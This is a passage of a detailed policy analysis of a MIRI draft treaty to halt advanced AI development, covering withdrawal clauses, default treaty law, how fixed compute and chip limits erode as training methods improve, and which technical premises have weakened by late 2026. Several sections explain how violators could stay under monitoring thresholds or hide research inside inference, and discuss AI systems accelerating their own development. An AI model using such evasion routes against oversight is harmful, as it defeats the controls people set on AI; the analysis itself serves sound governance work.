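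The handover would affect much more than AI, because the draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology as advanced, and that includes many chips for phones and cars. A departing country could therefore lose much of its electronics industry.

The drafters want leaving to be unattractive, because one country's exit could restart the AI race. They also think few countries would want to leave, since members can use AI chips and outsiders can't get them. That argument is fair for a country that imports its chips, but weaker for the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, and for China, which is building its own supply chain.

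Critics doubt that a superpower would ever sign such a clause, or obey it. A government that leaves because it feels threatened has a strong reason to keep its most valuable strategic equipment. The surrender also needs the Executive Council's approval, and a departing council member presumably keeps its veto during the notice period. The United States could therefore announce its withdrawal and then block every plan for storing its chips. Once it had left, China would be the only remaining founding member and might run the whole coalition, since consensus would require only its own agreement.

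The drafters call withdrawal a challenge in practice, and one of them has said they have little confidence in these terms. The drafters mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or data centres in third countries. These would still work against a government that refused to cooperate, but the first two depend on hardware security that doesn't exist yet.

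North Korea is the usual example of the danger of a country leaving a treaty. In 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, then reversed the decision, and in 2003 it announced its withdrawal again. It later tested nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. The James Martin Center's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still counts it among the 191 parties and calls its withdrawal "legally contested". The treaty's members still haven't solved the problem of withdrawal. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), which eleven of them, known as the Vienna Group of Ten, submitted to a preparatory meeting, includes "discouraging withdrawal" among its subjects.

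A government might also try to avoid Article XV. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties between states, lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. This applies only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent, the change radically transforms what the state still has to do, and the parties did not foresee it. Finke thinks an outside state with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is a likely example of such a change. That argument would be hard to win under the MIRI draft, because the drafters plainly foresaw dangerous projects outside the coalition.

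### When would the limits end?

The conditions for lifting the limits appear only in the MIRI draft's accompanying report. They include a proven record in alignment research, agreement that the methods work for ASI, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or concentration of power. The Executive Council would decide whether to lift the limits, and either founding member could use its place there to keep them indefinitely.

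The main rival is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, which does have dates. As *Agreements Have a Clock* describes it, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Some of Plan A's supporters object that the MIRI draft lacks an exit plan and that its research ban would slow the alignment research needed to end the pause. One reports that regimes of this kind often broke down in wargames.

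Defenders of the MIRI approach reply that its council can relax the rules once developers make a credible case for safety, and that anything more specific would be guesswork today. The drafters also think a five-year pause might not be long enough. The concern about guesswork is reasonable, but a government still needs to know who will decide and what evidence will count. Adding a procedure for that decision would improve the draft, even without fixed criteria.

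A voluntary pause may stop being sustainable before its end date. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rivals that both pause while the supply of computing power keeps growing. More compute lets a cheater catch up faster, even if neither side has improved its AI. In one example, the trailing rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. The catch-up time falls below the level that would support a voluntary agreement at month 18.9, well before a five-year pause would end. Article VI of the MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting the council limit the annual production of AI chips, but the council doesn't have to use that power, and either member could block it.

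Finke looked at how earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment handle their own endings. None sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty because it has succeeded. Most only explain how a dissatisfied state can leave. An AI agreement would have to do something new here, so Finke grades seven possible ways to relax a compute limit:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
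| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

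Finke gives the most weight to tracking the real risk, followed by sovereignty. Progress on safety tracks that risk best, but someone has to define what counts as progress. One possible test would require a system above a set level of capability to produce no harmful output while motivated testers attack it. In a recent public challenge, several testers beat all ten test cases within five days, so current systems would probably fail.

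The other options are open to manipulation. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause AI incidents on purpose. If the limits could end only once a global project existed, a state whose participation was essential could keep them in place by refusing to join. If the limits ended on a fixed date, companies could spend the final years preparing to race.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 ozone convention, under which states studied the problem before accepting binding limits, but it would put the limits first.

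A member could also leave for extraordinary reasons on four months' notice, compared with twelve in the MIRI draft. Four months would be at the 28th percentile of notice periods among 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke bases the period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, because a longer wait might let an outsider catch up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

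The two proposals differ most in what happens when members disagree. In the MIRI draft the ban continues, so a government that wants more caution can keep it in place by refusing to lift it. Under Finke's plan the limits end after five years unless members agree to extend them, so a government that wants to race can withhold agreement and wait. If the drafters are right about the danger, letting the limits end by default is a bad choice. Negotiators could combine the two proposals by creating Finke's organisation, giving it five years to propose conditions, and keeping the limits in force until members approve those conditions.

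### What the Vienna Convention would fill in

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has default rules for most of the final clauses missing from the MIRI draft, so a court wouldn't throw the draft out for lacking them. China is a party to the convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

| Missing clause | Default rule | Effect on the MIRI draft |
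| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature and ratification | States choose how to give their consent | Governments could disagree about whether a signature alone binds them |
| Entry into force | The treaty starts when all the negotiating states have consented | One slow legislature could hold up everyone |
| New members | A state can usually join later only if all the parties agree | Any member could keep a country out |
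| Reservations | States may attach them unless they conflict with the treaty's purpose; if the treaty founds an organisation, the relevant organ must accept them | The Executive Council would probably have to rule on each one |
| Languages | Every language version that the negotiators authenticate has equal force | Lawyers would compare "significantly" with its Chinese translation |

Some of these defaults would seriously weaken the agreement. The drafters want to add members quickly, but under the usual rule a single small country could veto a newcomer. Countries could also use reservations to exempt themselves from important articles. China might refuse to grant asylum to whistleblowers, for example, and the United States might exclude its military data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by banning reservations to its articles, and an AI agreement should probably do the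 same.

The start date needs the most thought. The American president normally needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, which could take months or years. Meanwhile, companies would have a strong incentive to train the largest models they could, because people may keep using models made before the agreement takes effect. Between signature and that date, the Vienna Convention only forbids states from defeating the treaty's purpose, a rule too vague to stop a particular training run. But the convention also lets states apply a treaty provisionally, so negotiators could make the training limits start on the day of signature.

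The agreement would also have to specify which countries must ratify it before it takes effect. Miotti's threshold of any two countries is too low, but requiring a long list of specific countries is risky too. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force. It might work better to require only the United States, China and the few countries that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them.

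The MIRI draft gets a 1 for the missing clauses and a 3 for withdrawal. Nobody has yet written the procedure for certifying that a departing country is harmless. Miotti's final clauses also get a 3, because they lack only rules on reservations and amendments. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gets a 1.

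## How quickly does a training-compute limit stop meaning what it meant?

Even if every country obeyed the MIRI draft, developers could train better models each year under its 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Every text with a fixed compute threshold has this problem, although the thresholds differ by a factor of 100,000.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Text | What happens above it |
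| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | Compute cap treaty, 2023 version | Regulation |
| 10²² | MIRI draft | Reporting, approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft | Ban on post-training, including further training of older models |
| 10²³ | Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Ban on new training runs |
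| 10²⁴ | Compute cap treaty | Ban on development, possession and use |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | Ban |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Reporting to the government |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53, from 2025 | Duties to publish safety information |

Scholefield and colleagues also list thresholds of 10²⁴ FLOP from Robert Trager and colleagues and 10²⁵ FLOP from the campaign group PauseAI. The international proposals mostly set lower thresholds than the laws do. This makes sense because the laws are meant to supervise a few of the largest developers, while most of the proposals are meant to stop dangerous models from existing.

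There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many models exceed each threshold as of late 2026. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ that year. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so any count has to rely on estimates.

### How a fixed number loosens

Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a limit of C FLOP allows a model that would have taken C × gᵗ FLOP when the limit was set. To keep the same ability out of reach, the coalition would have to lower the limit to C / gᵗ FLOP.

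Scher and colleagues use a g of 3. At that rate, training with 10²⁴ FLOP achieves after one year what originally took 3 × 10²⁴, after two years what took 9 × 10²⁴, and after about 4.2 years what took 10²⁶. They chose their limits with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind, so by late 2029 a legal training run could match the largest runs of 2025. If g is 10, this happens in two years, around August 2027.

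The drafters knew about this and left a margin by setting the ceiling slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A threefold margin lasts one year if g is 3, and less than six months if g is 10. With either value, the margin had run out by August 2026.

By December 2026, sixteen months of progress at a g of 3 have loosened the limit by a factor of 4.3. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could now train a comparable model within the limit. To make the limit as strict as it was originally, negotiators would have to lower it from 10²⁴ FLOP to 2.3 × 10²³, or to 4.6 × 10²² with a g of 10.

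A compute limit is still useful because it would greatly slow the growth of effective compute, meaning actual compute adjusted for better methods, though it wouldn't stop it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute of frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in methods, this meant effective compute was growing roughly 13-fold a year. Under a fixed ceiling, it would grow threefold a year.

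### The 16-chip limit wears out faster

The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Under the draft's assumptions, that much hardware would take 7.3 days to reach the threshold for monitoring, 10²² FLOP, and two years to reach the threshold for the ban, 10²⁴ FLOP.

That two-year wait provides the protection, because few people would run a secret project that long to produce a model of 2025 quality. But the wait shrinks as methods improve. The table shows how long 16 H100s would need to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run that used mid-2025 methods.

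| Training starts | If g is 3 | If g is 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Mid-2026 | 8 months | 73 days |
| Mid-2027 | 81 days | 7 days |
| Mid-2028 | 27 days | 18 hours |

A violator can even finish sooner by waiting to start. If g is 3, someone who began in mid-2025 and kept using the same methods would finish in mid-2027, while someone who waited a year would finish about four months earlier.

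To restore the two-year wait, the coalition would have to reduce the chip limit at the same rate, to 16 / gᵗ. The limit would fall below one chip after 2.5 years if g is 3, and after 1.2 years if g is 10. Scher and colleagues mention a possible cut to 8 H100-equivalents, but halving the limit would offset less than eight months of progress at their own rate.

The coalition could easily change the FLOP figure, but a much lower chip limit would be very hard to enforce. Inspectors already have no reliable way to find every cluster of a few dozen chips, let alone every machine with two.

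Lowering the monitored threshold creates a different problem. The drafters picked 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. If g is 3, keeping up with two years of progress would mean lowering the threshold to about 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s reach in less than a day. Inspectors would then have to read the training code of a great many university projects.

### Where the factor of three comes from

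*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. The estimate uses more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted text from two standard collections, Wikitext and the Penn Treebank. A halving time of eight months gives a g of 2.8, which people usually round to 3. The confidence interval gives a g of 1.8 to 5.3, which is a wide range for a treaty to depend on.

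Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone contributed as much as about two years of average progress. Another advance of that size could shorten a limit's useful life by two years, with little warning.

The evidence since then is mixed. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) explains the threefold figure as a gain in effective compute. It also includes a guess that progress measured only by text prediction had recently been somewhat slower than threefold, partly because companies had moved their effort to reinforcement learning and better data.

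Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this more directly. They took one openly published model recipe and one public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. Using ten fairly easy benchmarks, they estimated that better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a g of 1.9.

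Their result is a problem for a research ban that concentrates on algorithms, because a company can improve its data by filtering web pages more carefully, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether this counts as research. But their largest training runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the MIRI ceiling, and relied on public data and recipes. Leading companies may well have better data and recipes.

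Scale matters here because some improvements hardly help small models but help large ones a lot. Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to show how this can distort g. In his example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the company reports a roughly threefold gain.

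But part of that gain exists only because the second run was larger. Davidson suggests running the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale and asking how much compute the old methods would need to match the result. In his example they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is only a 2.5-fold gain.

Davidson is interested in whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, but his second calculation is also the right one for a treaty, because a compute limit holds the size of the training run fixed. He mentions rumours of tenfold gains each year and guesses that companies calculate them the first way. If so, a g of 10 is probably too high for runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and is more useful as a stress test than as a forecast.

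| Yearly factor g | Basis | 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ after | 16-chip limit falls below one chip after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | Slow end of the range from Ho and colleagues | 7.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.9 | Patel and Han, small models | 7.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 3 | MIRI draft | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 5.3 | Fast end of the range from Ho and colleagues | 2.8 years | 1.7 years |
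| 10 | Rumours mentioned by Davidson | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

A single g may not be the right way to describe progress. Wilson (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested designs in which the model grows during training. One with 7.4 billion parameters matched the 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on the CORE benchmarks with about 20 times less compute. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a 20-fold saving over six years isn't unusual. The trend with model size matters more for a treaty, because the savings grew as Wilson trained larger models, so the factor would be higher near the ceiling than in a small experiment.

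Wilson's comparison also shows how a run can fall below a threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, the GPT-3 version took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, that run would need written approval from inspectors. A run that needed a twentieth of the compute would take about 10²¹ FLOP, and its developer wouldn't have to tell anyone.

### OpenAI's figures from November 2026

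When a language model predicts text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were tossing a coin each time. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

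On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's internal record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers use it as a shared basis for safety standards. Two days later, Cotra and Denain analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026).

The record covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. After pre-training, each was tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. Cotra and Denain left a newer internal model out of the calculation.

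There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding from this that a number written into a treaty can't last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers what may be the simplest explanation for the steep part of the curve, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use the computing power that had built up. If that's right, the steep part is mostly catching up, and the curve should flatten again.

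The two slopes give some support to this. If the steeper slope continued until November 2026, the average since late 2022 is roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate and a third of the new one. But a catch-up can coincide with a real acceleration, and nobody outside the company can yet tell how much each contributed.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some doubts about the measurements. OpenAI admits that the test text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the scores. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, and thinks the data should increase confidence that AI progress is accelerating.

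Another worry is that recent models train on more code, so they might do better on a test of code without being better in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 reasoning models that anyone can download and found that the main result hardly changed between web text, code and other material. This makes the code explanation less likely, although OpenAI's models may behave differently.

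### Why a faster fall in loss isn't the same as a higher g

Developers can reduce the loss with better methods or simply with more compute. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, loss falls predictably as compute grows, following a power law. In its simplest form:

loss = a × (compute)^−α

Here a and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If methods improve by a factor g each year, the compute in the formula becomes compute × gᵗ after t years. The published loss is then a single number that reflects simultaneous changes in compute and methods.

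If α is 0.05, for example, a 5% cut in loss needs about 2.8 times as much effective compute. One company could get this by using 2.8 times as many FLOP with no improvement in its methods, so its g would be 1. Another could get the same cut with unchanged compute by improving its methods, so its g would be 2.8. To tell the two apart, we'd need to know how much compute went into each model as well as its loss.

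In this formula, equal percentage cuts in loss require equal multiplications of effective compute, so it would also be a mistake to multiply the old g by seven. If effective compute had been growing by half each year, a decline in loss seven times as fast would mean effective compute growing by a factor of 1.5^7, or about 17, each year. That factor would still include both better methods and more chips. More realistic formulas add a minimum loss, because some text is unpredictable, and would give different answers.

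Loss also doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Mowshowitz points out that pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's products got far better.

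Ivanov found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models. So about half of the progress continued even with perplexity held fixed (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Post-training probably explains most of this continued progress.

OpenAI's pre-training loss and measured AI capabilities have also improved quickly at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which progressed two to three times as fast as earlier ones. OpenAI's pre-training loss was almost flat in those years. The pattern at least partly reversed in 2026, when loss started falling quickly while two capability indexes stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR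 föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

So we can't infer from OpenAI's data that g has changed from 3 to 10, or to any other value. But the data do make it riskier to assume that a rate estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 still holds. Pachocki also expects that a burst of discoveries about training methods, with AI systems contributing, could come as early as 2027. For planning, 3 still seems a reasonable middle value for g, but I would not want a treaty to depend on it.

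### What a research ban would change

All of these rates are for research that continues freely. Article VIII of the MIRI draft is supposed to lower g, so the drafters need separate estimates of g for the years before and after the agreement takes effect.

Most of the loosening may happen before the agreement takes effect. If it took effect in January 2028 with its numbers unchanged, the ceiling would already have loosened about 14-fold at a g of 3, and about 250-fold at a g of 10. A research ban can't reverse this, because the methods would already be public or in company files.

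After that, the ban could help a great deal. If progress fell to 10% of its earlier rate, in line with the cautious end of Scher's guess for frontier research, the 4.2 years would become 42. That is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers could pursue the most promising ideas first and AI systems could do some of the work. Even so, a compute ceiling should last much longer with a research ban than without one.

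### More chips, and more owners

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Extra chips let more people carry out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, though they don't change what such a run can produce. If g is 3, the amount of 2025-quality training that each year's new chips could do would grow about 7.5-fold a year. Inspectors would also have more clusters to register, and that number would grow faster if the coalition lowered the 16-chip limit to keep up with better methods.

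Growing compute causes the opposite problem for the laws that only supervise developers, because a threshold that once covered a few exceptional models comes to cover many ordinary ones. At 4.5-fold growth a year, a developer whose largest run is 10²⁴ FLOP passes 10²⁶ in about three years. Meanwhile, better methods let some dangerous models stay below the threshold.

### Is compute still worth counting?

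Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, criticised compute thresholds in 2024. In Scholefield and colleagues' summary, she argued that the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law, so compute is a limited guide to risk. People also disagree about whether to count only pre-training compute or to include post-training and inference.

The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as an "initial filter" to identify the models that deserve a closer look, with other tests then determining how risky each one is. They found the alternatives harder to use. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and model designs are hard to quantify. The number of parameters tends to rise with compute but is harder to monitor.

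Both sides are right about different parts of the MIRI draft. Its threshold of 10²² FLOP is a filter, because inspectors examine the code and data of each run above it. If the number is somewhat too low, the main drawback is extra paperwork. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP instead makes any run above it illegal unless the Coalition Technical Body grants an exception. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports the ceiling much less, and Hooker's criticism applies to it fully.

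A filter can still miss dangerous models if nobody updates it. Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. If g is 3, a threshold drifts by about 20% in two months, compared with a factor of three between annual meetings. If g is 10, it drifts by almost 50% in two months. Whether the coalition could legally revise thresholds that quickly is a separate problem.

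Pachocki's proposal would replace part of this guesswork with a limit on loss. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough. Any improvement in pre-training shows up in the loss, whether it comes from chips, data or algorithms, so a loss limit wouldn't loosen the way a FLOP limit does.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it ignores reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the wait to find better training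 methods. If Ivanov's result also holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

Loss would also be harder to verify between rivals. An inspector can estimate a run's maximum FLOP by counting chips and hours, but needs access to the model to measure its loss. Scores are hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently, and a developer could make a model look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

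The MIRI draft could use both measures without replacing its ceiling. Article IV already lets the Coalition Technical Body obtain copies of models from monitored runs, and inspectors would know how much compute each run used. If they tested those models on the same secret collection of text every few months, they could use the results and the compute figures to estimate g for pre-training at the scale the treaty allows. They would need separate capability tests for post-training. The coalition could then adjust its limits based on measured progress instead of a rate from 2024.

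## Which clauses assume that AI is built as it was in 2025?

Lowering a compute limit helps only while a model's danger depends on the compute used to train it. The MIRI draft rests on several factual premises like this one. Scher and colleagues dated many of them in their notes, with phrases like "as of mid-2025", "as of August 2025" and "the algorithms of 2025", so they are fairly easy to check. They thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that new capabilities or methods could make it less effective.

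A premise has failed if the evidence from late 2026 contradicts it. It has weakened if it is still partly true but is no longer enough on its own to justify its clause. It has held if negotiators could still rely on it.

### Capability comes mainly from large training runs

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP because, according to Scher and colleagues, more capable and hazardous models in mid-2025 took "correspondingly larger training runs to create". They wrote that AI had advanced mainly because developers put more computing power into training.

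Developers now have other ways to improve results. One is reinforcement learning after pre-training, which Article IV limits with a lower ceiling. Another is inference scaling, which means using more compute each time the model answers, either to work through a problem in many more steps or to produce several answers and pick the best. Inference scaling doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't count as training.

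The draft sets no limit on total inference. In a year, a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could use more than 300 times the 10²⁴ FLOP training ceiling to run an old model.

Scher and colleagues name OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models as an early sign that their plan may rely too heavily on the assumption that AI needs large amounts of compute to improve. They worry most about a sudden innovation that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning, because there might be little warning. In their notes on Article VIII, they therefore call for a ban on research into better inference algorithms as well as better training. The article's list mentions only "methods for training", so it should be changed to "methods for training or running".

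The evidence from 2026 is mixed on how much AI progress still comes from pre-training. Zhang (2026), in *给 Gemini 道歉，请自觉排队* ("Apologise to Gemini, and please queue up"), links the coding and agent abilities of Google's Gemini 4 models to post-training on real engineering tasks. Ivanov's comparison of downloadable models also suggests that about half of recent progress didn't come from better pre-training. But OpenAI's pre-training loss began falling much faster in 2026, so pre-training still matters.

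This premise has weakened. The ceiling would still block the largest new models, but it wouldn't freeze the abilities of the old ones.

Two other proposals limit computing speed as well as total training compute. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* caps speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and *Keep the Future Human* at 10²⁰, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. If such a cap applies to a whole data centre, it restricts inference too. But both proposals allow training runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling. Under the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body could impose a speed cap without an amendment, since Article VII already lets it restrict how fast chips operate, although only to help verify what they are doing.

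### Running an existing model can't advance AI research much

Article VII lets people keep using existing models, so inspectors mainly have to tell training from inference. That is enough only if inference is safe. Scher and colleagues thought it probably was, because the AIs of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence just by being used. They cited independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033, and they wanted the halt to start before that happened.

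The best evidence now comes from companies that use AI to build AI. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

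AI could write most of the code without speeding up the research much, because faster coding doesn't shorten experiments that occupy scarce chips for weeks. If coding takes up 30% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, but everything else takes as long as before, the project still needs 73% of the original time. It runs only about 1.4 times as fast.

In an interview published by the Financial Times on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He didn't claim that the process runs by itself. Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists tasks involved in the process, such as designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging.

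His remarks make it harder to treat the October finding as settled. They don't overturn it, because "a major factor" isn't a measurement, and AI can contribute a lot to a project without greatly shortening it.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic points to a larger effect. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautiously attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

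Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Negotiators don't need to settle this disagreement, because Article VII runs into problems as soon as running a model substantially advances AI research, which is probably already happening at Anthropic.

This premise no longer holds for the leading models of late 2026, though it was reasonable for those of August 2025. If the agreement took effect in 2027, today's models would be the "existing" ones that people could keep running.

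A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could run roughly 100,000 copies of a model at once, each writing 50 tokens per second. For comparison, the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff in 2025. This estimate assumes that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, and that the data centre works at a tenth of the rate the drafters assume for training. It would then produce 5 million tokens per second in total.

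Using those copies for prohibited research would still be illegal under Article VIII. But to catch it, inspectors would have to find out what the models were working on, and the same machines might hold private conversations and trade secrets. AI companies already screen for customers who want help with biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues say it's unclear how comprehensive that screening is. They expect inference monitoring to become harder and more expensive as models improve, and perhaps impossible.

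Slower connections between chips wouldn't help here, because a model can write research code over the same links that it uses to answer customers.

### Old models are tolerable if nobody can retrain them much

Since governments can't recall models that people have already downloaded, the draft relies on its 10²³ FLOP ceiling for post-training. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ceiling allows further training using up to 2% of the original compute.

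That strictness makes sense because the step from GPT-4o to o1 showed how much a small amount of extra training can add when a model also spends more compute on its answers. Scher and colleagues mention that a new prompting method could also make an old AI much better at some important task without retraining, and they want the Coalition Technical Body to watch for this. However, Article XIII lets the Body require tests only of models made through declared training or post-training. The article should cover older models too.

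The chip limit doesn't fill the gap. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it would fit on hardware that nobody has to declare. In 2025 that hardware cost about $500,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a company or a criminal group.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have also kept improving, as Ivanov's tests showed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AI systems in general as matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of fields. If open-weight models take a year to catch up with the best closed ones, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of today's AI research assistants by the end of 2027.

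This premise has weakened and will keep weakening as long as developers release stronger models. The post-training ceiling is still worth having because it would prevent the largest modifications. But it was a reasonable compromise for the open-weight models of 2025, and negotiators would need to reconsider it in light of the models people had downloaded by the date of signature.

Miotti's ban on possessing and using large models doesn't rely on this premise, but to enforce the ban, governments would have to search private computers worldwide for copies.

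### Interviews with a few thousand people can reveal forbidden research

The interviews, employment checks and auditors in Article IX are practical only if few people can do the research.

Scher and colleagues based their estimate of 5,000 technical staff on the contributors named in publications about six AI models. The lists ranged from 168 names for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and totaled 2,708. They then allowed for other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail to count. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget.

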